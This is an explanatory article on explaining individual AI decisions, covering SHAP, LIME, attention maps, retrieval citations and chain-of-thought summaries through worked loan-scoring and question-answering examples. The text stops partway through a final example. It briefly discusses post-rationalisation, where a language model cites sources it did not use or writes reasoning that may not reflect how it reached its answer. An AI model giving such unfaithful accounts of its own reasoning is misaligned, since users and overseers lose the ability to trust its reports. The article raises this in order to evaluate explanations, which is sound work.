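# Explaining individual AI decisions: SHAP, LIME, attention maps, retrieval citations and chain-of-thought summaries

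## What it means to explain one AI output

A local explanation describes why an AI model gave one particular output, such as a loan applicant's score or the answer to a question. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, illustrate the difference with a small decision tree, a model made up of yes-or-no tests. A drawing of the whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one person's data took through it is a local one. Many models in use are far too complex to draw, so people either calculate a local explanation afterwards with a separate method or rely on text that the model produced. Five kinds of local explanation are common: SHAP values, LIME weights, attention maps, citations to retrieved documents, and the model's written reasoning or a summary of it.

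### A loan applicant and an assistant

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model, which is a mathematical function that developers have fitted to past records. The model takes in three facts about the applicant, called features: yearly income, existing debt, and payments missed in the last two years. Its output is the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 20% or more. One applicant earns $38,000, owes $21,000 and has missed three payments. The score is 30%, so the bank turns the application down.

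Real credit models have many more features, but with only three we can easily query every combination. The table gives the score when some features keep the applicant's values and the rest are set to those of a typical applicant, who earns $55,000, owes $9,000 and has missed no payments.

| Features kept at the applicant's own values | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (the typical applicant) | 10% | Approve |
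| Income | 12% | Approve |
| Debt | 17% | Approve |
| Missed payments | 21% | Refuse |
| Income and debt | 22% | Refuse |
| Income and missed payments | 24% | Refuse |
| Debt and missed payments | 27% | Refuse |
| All three (the actual applicant) | 30% | Refuse |

The other case is an assistant that runs on a language model, which takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Someone asks which opened first, the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge. In a process called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches five passages from a document collection and adds them to the question before the language model generates an answer. Passage 1 is a history of the bridge and passage 2 is a page about the tower, and each gives the structure's opening year. Passage 3, an article on nineteenth-century engineering, mentions both structures without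 giving either date. Passages 4 and 5, on Paris ticket prices and suspension cables, don't help answer the question.

The model first writes some reasoning, its chain of thought, in which it notes the two years and compares them. It then answers that the Brooklyn Bridge opened first, in 1883, and the Eiffel Tower followed in 1889. It cites passage 1 for the earlier date and passage 2 for the later one. Both dates are also common in the kind of text language models are trained on, so the model could probably have answered correctly without the passages.

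### Five questions behind "why"

*Questioning the AI* (2020) introduced a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems, and argued that the right explanation depends on the question. As Liao and Varshney describe it, the bank holds more than 50 questions in nine groups, among them why this result, why not another, how to get a different one, and what if an input changed. Assistants that cite documents and reason in text raise further questions. For the loan and the bridge, five matter:

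- Which inputs moved the score?
- What change would alter the decision?
- Which source backs this statement?
- Which source produced it?
- What steps led to the output?

A feature attribution usually answers the question about inputs. It gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. For the loan applicant, missed payments contributed most. Clearing them alone lowers the score from 30% to 22%. Substituting a typical debt instead lowers it to 24%, and substituting a typical income lowers it to 27%.

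But 22% is still a refusal, and no single change in the table would get this applicant the loan. Clearing the missed payments would be enough if the applicant also cut the debt (12%) or earned a typical income (17%), even though income moved the score least of the three. An applicant who learns only that missed payments mattered most could pay every bill on time for two years, reapply, and be refused again. Readers can also misjudge the direction of a change. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a user who correctly picks out the most important features from a chart that shows only contributions to the current score, then wrongly infers that increasing a feature with a negative contribution would improve the outcome.

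The gap between moving a score and altering a decision can be total. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct a model with three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and this score:

A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

The system's decision is "yes" when the score is at least 1. With all three features present, the score is 22. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, gives A₃ the largest value, 10, and gives A₁ and A₂ 6 each. But A₃ has no effect on the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is already enough for a "yes". Without A₃, the score drops to 2 and the decision is still "yes". The decision changes only if A₁ and A₂ are both removed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a defect in SHAP,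 since its designers built it to explain scores.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would alter the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It is closer to what a refused applicant wants, but it also covers less than it seems to. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, but she will then be 34, and the explanation doesn't guarantee that the model would approve a 34-year-old with the same balance.

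Explaining the steps that led to a decision is different from explaining what would have reversed it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, a woman with bad credit whose lender rejects her because of her gender without checking her credit score. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked the score and rejected her anyway. Changing only her gender would not have reversed the decision, but her gender still caused it. Someone who only tests single changes to the application will miss this, because finding it requires a record of what the lender's procedure actually did.

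Passage 2 supports the assistant's date of 1889, as anyone can confirm by reading it. It is much harder to tell whether the model took the date from that passage, because it may have drawn on its training instead. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of Germany. The answer "Berlin", with a citation to a document that agrees, looks the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had it and then found a document to match. The second case is called post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) warns that a system can return the right answer and cite a source it did not use.

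Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) name the two relations in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a statement, and contributive attribution identifies the training data that influenced it. (The numbers that SHAP and LIME return are also called attributions, but in a different sense.) A user who wants to know whether 1889 is right needs corroboration, while a developer who wants to know why the assistant keeps giving a wrong date needs the contributing source, which a fact-check will not identify.

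The steps in the chain of thought compare two years. The model may have reached its answer through that comparison, or the answer may have been fixed before the comparison was written, in which case the text would read the same.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Most later work relies on this distinction. Both terms are older, but Jacovi and Goldberg showed that researchers often conflated them, and argued that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation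 may be the worst possible case there, because it carries legal weight and shows no sign of being wrong.

Suppose the bank in the loan case trains a second model on letters its loan officers wrote. This model receives the application and the decision, but has no access to the scoring model. It writes, "Your income is too low for the amount you wish to borrow." Most people would readily accept this explanation, but it is unfaithful. Income contributed least to the score, and a typical income would have left the applicant at 27%, still well within the range for refusal. Training on human explanations rewards text that resembles them, whether or not it reflects how the scoring model produced the score.

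Reading an explanation carefully therefore cannot show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it by looking would already understand the model and need no explanation. They are equally wary of measuring how well people perform with an explanation's help. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its output.

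They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it loses something, and should be judged on whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose. One common test of faithfulness keeps only the inputs that the explanation picks out and checks whether the output stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. If only the missed payments are kept, the score is 21% and the bank still refuses, which counts in favour of the explanation "missed payments". If they are removed, the score is 22% and the bank still refuses, which counts against it.

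Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that faithfulness tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the general requirement that an explanation accurately represent the model leaves open what exactly the explanation asserts, which comparisons are relevant to it, and how to combine the results. Calling an explanation "faithful" is therefore incomplete without specifying the test used.

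Stability is the degree to which repeated runs, or nearly identical inputs, give the same explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines this formally for inputs. With the model, data and explanation method fixed, an explanation is locally stable if it changes by no more than a small bound δ for every input within a distance r of the original. The paper reserves the word "robustness" for a different property, sensitivity to changes in the model, the data or the method's settings.

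An explanation method can easily be stable without being right. If the bank sent every refused applicant the same notice, listing income first, debt second and missed payments third, the notice would stay the same from one run to the next and when income changed by a dollar. But for this applicant, the order would be exactly backwards. Real methods can come close to this. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes image-highlighting methods that produce much the same picture whether the model has learned its task or consists of random numbers.

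Unstable explanations can come from the explanation method or from the model. Many researchers treat instability as a fault in the method, but *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model's behaviour may change abruptly between two similar people, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. Running the method twice on the identical input helps to tell the two causes apart. If a fixed scoring model gives the same score both times but the explanations differ, the cause is the method, usually its random sampling.

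### What the five methods return

SHAP and LIME both calculate feature attributions. SHAP divides the credit among features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear surrogate model to the results. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. An analyst can use either method just by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, but some faster versions of SHAP, such as TreeSHAP, work only for one type of model and need its internal structure.

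An attention map shows the attention weights inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At each layer, every position in the text draws information from other positions, and an attention weight is the share that one position gives to another. People often read a large weight as a sign of importance, but it measures only how the layer mixed information.

Language models write the other explanations themselves, except for citations that a separate search step adds afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls such self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", partly because the model generates them by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about that process.

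The raw chain of thought may also be unavailable. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its reasoning models but offers a summary on request, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. Anthropic also returns a summary, though many of its models omit it by default. The full text is available from models people can download and run themselves, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

| Method | What it returns | Access it needs | Calculated or written | Question it addresses |
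|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | One number per feature, adding up to the gap between this score and a reference score | Queries only; model internals for some faster versions | Calculated from outside | Which inputs moved the score? |
| LIME weights | The weights of a simple model fitted around this input | Queries only | Calculated from outside | Which inputs moved the score, judging by similar cases? |
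| Attention maps | Shares between positions in the text, for each layer | Model internals | Calculated from the model's internal numbers | Where did a layer draw information from? Often taken as: which inputs mattered? |
| Retrieval citations | Links from statements to passages | The provider's interface, plus the passages | Written by the model, or attached afterwards by a separate step | Which source backs this statement? Often taken as: which source produced it? |
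| Chain of thought, or a summary of it | Text that sets out reasoning | The model itself for the full text; often only a summary through the provider's interface | Written by a model | What steps led to the output? |

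## Calculating SHAP values for one prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had explained single predictions this way by 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share the same form, a base value plus one number per feature.

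### Two features by hand

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a model that uses two features instead of the bank's three. This model predicts the risk of default from whether an applicant has a high income and whether they have past arrears. A second applicant has both a high income and past arrears.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 |
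| High income | 0.20 |
| Past arrears | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.40 |

The applicant's score is 0.40. The baseline, 0.30, is the average score of all applicants, so SHAP has a difference of 0.10 to divide.

How much each feature adds depends on which comes first. If we add income first, the risk falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and adding arrears then raises it to 0.40. Income has contributed −0.10 and arrears +0.20. If we add arrears first, the risk jumps to 0.60 and income then brings it down to 0.40, so arrears contribute +0.30 and income −0.20. Nothing favours one order over the other, so the Shapley value averages them:

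- Income: (−0.10 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.15
- Arrears: (+0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = +0.25

The two values add up to +0.10, the whole difference from the baseline.

### The formula and its properties

For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The symbols mean:

- φᵢ (phi) is the value for feature i, and d is the number of features.
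- S is a set of features that the model already knows, often called a coalition, and |S| is how many it contains.
- v(S) is the score when the model knows only the features in S.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the score when we add feature i to that set.
- The exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.

The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, the features before i are exactly those in S, so the formula gives the same average over orders as before. The first applicant's score was 30%, compared with 10% for a typical applicant, and there are six possible orders of the features. The table shows the change in the score, in percentage points, as each feature takes on the applicant's own value.

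| Order | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | +2 | +10 | +8 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | +2 | +6 | +12 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | +5 | +7 | +8 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | +3 | +7 | +10 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | +3 | +6 | +11 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | +3 | +6 | +11 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+3** | **+7** | **+10** |

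Why average over orders, when there are simpler ways to divide 20 points? Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that always change the score by the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

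*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which breaks the scores into pieces. In the two-feature case, income alone changes the risk by −0.10 and arrears alone by +0.30. Together those changes would give a score of 0.50, but the actual score is 0.40, so the combination accounts for a further −0.10. The null-player and efficiency properties assign the first piece wholly to income and the second wholly to arrears. Symmetry and efficiency then require the joint piece to be split evenly, −0.05 each. Additivity lets us add up the pieces, which again gives −0.15 for income and +0.25 for arrears. Any set of scores breaks into pieces like these in exactly one way, so no other attribution satisfies all four properties.

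Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy requires the base value and the features' SHAP values to add up to the model's output. Missingness assigns zero to any feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its SHAP value does not fall. A method that returns one number per feature but doesn't compute Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

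*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a method that breaks consistency. An older method for decision trees, by Saabas, credits features only in the order in which the tree tests them. Its values add up correctly, but a feature's value can fall when the model is changed to rely on that feature more.

These proofs cover only how to divide the payoff once every v(S) is fixed. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compared several methods described as having the Shapley guarantees and found that they gave different values for the same input, even when computed exactly. The methods differed in how they scored an input with some of its features missing.

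### Filling in absent features

Most models cannot score an application with a blank field, so SHAP software fills the field with values from background data, a set of reference applicants. Suppose the background in the two-feature case consists of six people.

| Income | Arrears | Number of people | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 2 | 0.10 |
| Low | No | 2 | 0.20 |
| High | Yes | 1 | 0.40 |
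| Low | Yes | 1 | 0.80 |

The baseline of 0.30 is their average risk. To find the score for "high income alone", we keep the applicant's income and use the arrears field from each of the six people in turn. Four have no arrears and two have some, so the average is (4 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.40) / 6 = 0.20. For "past arrears alone", we keep the applicant's arrears and use the six people's incomes, three high and three low, which gives (3 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.80) / 6 = 0.60.

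Merrick and Taly call each of these mixed records a composite input. They also show that calculating Shapley values against one reference person at a time and averaging the results gives the same values. We can then use the spread across reference people to calculate a confidence interval for each value.

Lundberg and Lee's original definition instead averages the model's predictions over people who share the applicant's known features. Taking the other features' values from everyone in the background is an approximation that assumes the features are independent. They are independent in this background, so both methods give the same SHAP values, but the results can differ when features are correlated.

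### The main estimators

Each feature can be present or absent, so d features produce 2ᵈ combinations. Three features produce 8, twenty produce about a million and thirty produce about a billion. The software must score each combination against every background row. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2022) that exact calculation is in general NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. With more features, users either estimate the values by sampling or exploit the structure of the model.

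**KernelSHAP** turns the problem into a weighted linear regression. Each data point is one coalition, described by a 1 for every feature present and a 0 for every feature absent, and the outcome is the model's average score for that coalition. The fitted coefficients are the SHAP values. A coalition with s of the d features present gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must match the baseline and the actual score exactly. Very small and very large coalitions count most: with ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but its usual weights don't produce Shapley values.

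Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. For the first applicant, it gives +3, +7 and +10, although the fitted line doesn't exactly match several of the scores used to fit it. For example, the line gives 10 + 3 + 7 = 20% for "income and debt", while the model's score is 22%.

When a model has many features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions. The SHAP library uses 2,048 by default, plus two per feature. Since version 0.47, it also keeps only ten features in the regression by default. With that default, at least twenty features in a thirty-feature model get a value of zero. The R package kernelshap calculates exact values for up to eight features and uses sampling for part of the calculation when there are more.

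**Permutation sampling** follows the hand calculation more directly. It adds the features one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the score, and averages those changes over many orders. The typical error halves when the number of independent orders quadruples. The version in the SHAP library runs through each order forwards and then backwards, so a single pair of passes gives exact values for any model whose features interact at most two at a time. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that KernelSHAP has the same property when it samples coalitions in matching pairs.

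The bank's three-feature model has a three-way interaction, so one pair of passes is not enough to calculate exact SHAP values. Going through income, debt and missed payments in that order and then in reverse gives +2.5, +8 and +9.5, while the exact values are +3, +7 and +10. Both sets add up to 20, so a correct total does not show that the software has sampled enough orders.

**TreeSHAP** works only for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees, which are common in credit scoring. It goes down each tree once, tracking what share of all possible coalitions would end up on each branch, instead of running the model once per coalition. It keeps coalitions of different sizes separate because the Shapley weight depends on size. For T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the number of steps grows in proportion to T × L × D². A model with 1,000 trees of 32 leaves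 and depth 5 needs on the order of 800,000 steps. With the exact formula, the number of steps doubles with each added feature.

This original version takes its background from the model, using the number of training examples that went down each branch. The other version uses background rows that the user supplies, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. As *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains, the two versions treat missing features differently, so their values can differ even though both are exact. The SHAP library uses the second version when the user supplies a background and the first otherwise. Its fast "approximate" option uses the Saabas method, which lacks the consistency guarantee.

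| Estimator | Works on | What it computes exactly | What it samples | Cost for 30 features and 100 background rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | Any model | Everything, for the chosen background | Nothing | About 107 billion model evaluations |
| KernelSHAP | Any model | The total; every value if it includes all coalitions | Coalitions | About 211,000 evaluations at the default setting |
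| Permutation sampling | Any model | The total; every value if interactions involve at most two features | Orders | 62,000 evaluations for ten forward-and-back cycles |
| TreeSHAP | Trees and sums of trees | Everything, for the chosen background | Nothing | Depends on the trees, not on the number of coalitions |

The time saved matters most when someone has to explain many predictions. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease dataset, and more than three years to calculate interactions between pairs of features as well. TreeSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster on models of moderate size.

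### Choices the user has to make

**Which background group.** The background determines the comparison. With all six people in it, the SHAP values explain why the second applicant's risk is 0.40 when the average is 0.30. But this applicant was refused, because the bank turns down anyone at 0.20 or above, and may prefer to know what set the application apart from successful ones. Only the two people with a high income and no arrears, at 0.10, would get a loan. With just those two as the background, the values change:

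| Background | Baseline | Income | Arrears | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | −0.15 | +0.25 | 0.40 |
| Approved applicants | 0.10 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.40 |

Both rows are correct. High income lowers this applicant's risk compared with the average applicant, but everyone the bank approved also has a high income, so it explains none of the gap between this applicant and the approved ones. All applicants are a sensible background for a developer checking how the model treats people in general. Approved applicants are a better background for explaining a refusal, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each refused applicant with real applicants who were approved. It also acknowledges that the Shapley rule does not determine which applicants to use as the background.

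The SHAP library's guide to its tree explainer recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows of background data. Lundberg and colleagues used 200. With fewer rows, the values depend more on which rows are sampled, while computing time rises in proportion to the number of rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit predictions with 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions each, or roughly ten seconds per prediction.

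Users can save time by using a single reference person or by condensing the data into a few cluster averages. A single reference is easy to describe, but anything unusual in that person's record affects every explanation. Hwang and colleagues point out that cluster averages change the background distribution and therefore the quantity being estimated, so more computing time will not recover the values for the full data.

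SHAP values for a credit model can be expressed in log-odds or probabilities. Many credit models add up evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default. A default risk of 0.50 is 0 in log-odds, and 0.20 is about −1.39. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) prefers log-odds because developers typically fit the models on that scale. Probabilities are easier for most readers and can be compared directly with a cut-off such as 20%.

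No simple formula converts SHAP values from one scale to the other, as Lundberg and colleagues note. Repeating the two-feature calculation with each score in log-odds gives −0.73 for income and +1.36 for arrears, from a baseline of −1.03. That baseline corresponds to a probability of 0.26, not 0.30, because averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities and then converting. KernelSHAP's "logit" setting averages the probabilities and then converts, which gives about −0.67 and +1.12. Anyone comparing two sets of SHAP values therefore needs to know which scale each uses and whether the software converted to it before or after averaging.

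**Single or grouped features.** A bank might treat debt and missed payments as one feature, "credit record", because a letter to the applicant would mention them together. For the first applicant, income would then get +2.5 and the credit record +17.5. The separate values for debt and missed payments add up to only +17. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that a group's value generally differs from the sum of its members' values, so a bank that wants reasons by group should define the groups before calculating SHAP values.

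Grouping features also reduces the number of combinations. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* guide describes a setting that hides and reveals related features together. This is much faster and may produce more realistic composite inputs, but separate features are more useful to a developer who needs to find one faulty field.

### Reading a force or waterfall plot

A waterfall plot stacks bars leading from the baseline to the applicant's score. Red bars raise the score and blue bars lower it, and the length of each bar shows the size of the feature's SHAP value. A force plot puts the same values on a single line, with red and blue segments meeting at the final score. The axis label matters because SHAP's tree explainer gives values in log-odds by default for a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, and a reader could mistake +1.36 for a probability.

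For the second applicant, the waterfall plot starts at 0.30, drops by 0.15 for income, and climbs by 0.25 for arrears to reach 0.40. The model's score with only income known is 0.20, not the 0.15 that the plot shows after the income bar, because each bar is an average over both orders rather than a step in a sequence. Only the start and end of the plot are scores that we can check.

The +0.25 for arrears means that, averaged over both orders, using this applicant's arrears in place of the background values raised the predicted risk by 25 percentage points. It is easy to read more into it than that:

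- It doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant had no arrears. The model's table puts a high earner without arrears at 0.10, which is a drop of 0.30.
- It isn't a fixed penalty for arrears. For an applicant with a low income and arrears, the same calculation against the same background gives arrears +0.35.
- It isn't a share of the score. Arrears contributed +0.25 and income −0.15 to a gap of 0.10, so arrears alone account for more than the whole gap.
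- It isn't evidence that arrears cause people to default. The value describes how this model responds to its inputs, and the model may be wrong about the world.

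## How SHAP values mislead

Correctly calculated SHAP values can still give a reader a false idea of the model. In the two-feature case, income and arrears were unrelated in the background data, so it made no difference how the software filled in absent features. In real credit data, features are usually correlated. A loan's size largely determines its monthly repayment, for example, and people with high incomes can usually borrow more. When features are correlated, two accepted ways of calculating SHAP values can give different answers about whether a feature matters at all.

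### Correlated features

A hypothetical bank holds two records of whether an applicant has past arrears, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One record, x₁, comes from its own files and the other, x₂, from a credit bureau. The two always agree, and half of all applicants have arrears. The model's score is x₁, so x₂ doesn't affect it. An applicant with arrears scores 1 and the average score is 0.5, so the SHAP values of the two features must add up to 0.5 for that applicant.

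Interventional (or marginal) SHAP fills in absent features from everyone in the background data. Conditional (or observational) SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's original definition, uses only people who share the applicant's known values. The two methods differ when only x₂ is known. Conditional SHAP then sets x₁ to 1, because everyone with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1.

| Features known | Score, filling in independently | Score, respecting the correlation |
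|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue against conditional SHAP, which gives half the credit to x₂, a feature the model doesn't use. Conditional SHAP still satisfies the null-player property, because that property concerns the scores in the table, and x₂ changes the score in the right-hand column.

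Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling-in on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should set it by hand and leave the others as they were. Setting x₂ by hand would not change x₁. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's independent approximation was right and the definition it approximated was wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had also objected to conditional values, which they found highly sensitive to sparse data. If only two people in the data share an applicant's known values, the average is calculated from those two.

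Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) disagree in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warning that assuming features are independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. They argue that the score for a set of known features should be the best guess at the applicant's actual score from those features alone. If x₂ is known to be 1, the best guess is 1, not 0.5.

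Independent filling-in also makes the software score applicants who cannot exist, such as someone with arrears in the bank's files but none at the bureau. The two-record example shows how much can depend on them. Write f(1,0) for the model's score when only the bank's record shows arrears, and f(0,1) for its score when only the bureau's does. For any model that gives real applicants the same scores as this one, the interventional value of x₁ is

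0.25 + [f(1,0) − f(0,1)] / 4

and x₂ gets the rest of the 0.5. No such applicants appear in the training data, so the data places no direct constraint on these two scores, yet they alone determine how the credit is split. On the other hand, they are also the only evidence of which record the model uses. A model that used only x₂ would have interventional values of 0 and 0.5. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, so it cannot distinguish them.

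Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values should depend on what the explanation is for. They first trained a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features to give log-odds, on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with the average applicant's values, and measured how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when they used interventional values to rank the features. Conditional values had given some of the credit to correlated features with little or no weight in the model, so replacing those features barely changed the prediction.

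But conditional values did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because a gene the model had dropped could still get credit through its correlation with one it had kept. An Elastic Net regression, which spreads its weights across correlated features, did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

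Conditional SHAP values can also help detect indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from four features that did not include body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with the features the model used. A bank could use the same method to check whether its model indirectly relies on a protected trait it left out, although Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for the trait.

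A refused applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so interventional values are usually the better choice. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also favours them for loan applicants, but acknowledges the problem of unrealistic inputs and proposes a decomposition that shows both kinds of value. Conditional values are also difficult to calculate in practice, because the distribution of the missing features given the known ones is typically unknown (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). The software has to approximate this distribution, so two conditional calculations can differ if they use different approximations.

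#### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how well explanation methods rank correlated features. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In one, the features were independent. In the other, most correlations were weak (median size about 0.20) and a few were stronger, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise.

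The study fitted four types of model to each dataset: linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. It then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two global methods, and compared each ranking with the true weights using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 500 repetitions, the rank correlation was close to 1 when the features were independent. When they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 for the top ten features, and some runs had a negative rank correlation. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

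The simulation compares the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each fitted model does, so it doesn't quite test Cickovic and Serafino's conclusion that these methods can obscure what drives a model. If a random forest relies on a correlated substitute for the true cause, a faithful explanation should rank the substitute highly, but that ranking would count as a mistake in the simulation. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using SHAP to discover what matters in the world than against using it to explain a particular model.

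Retraining can cause the same kind of substitution. One training run might produce a model that uses the bank's record of arrears, while another produces an equally accurate model that uses the bureau's. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the feature with the largest SHAP value in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that when features nearly duplicate one another, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the near-duplicates tied. So if the main reason given for refusing an applicant changes after the bank retrains its model, each explanation may still be correct for the model it describes.

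### A decisive feature with a value of zero

SHAP values can also be surprising when the features are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a decision tree with two yes-or-no features whose four combinations are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
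| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row, where both features are 1. Its output is 1, and the average output is 0.75. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so the only way to get a different output is to change x₁.

To calculate the SHAP values, we need the average output when only one feature is known. This average is 1 when only x₁ is known and (1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25 when only x₂ is known.

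- If we add x₁ first, the output rises from 0.75 to 1, and adding x₂ leaves it there. The changes are +0.25 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.
- If we add x₂ first, the output rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and adding x₁ brings it down to 1. The changes are +0.50 for x₂ and −0.25 for x₁.

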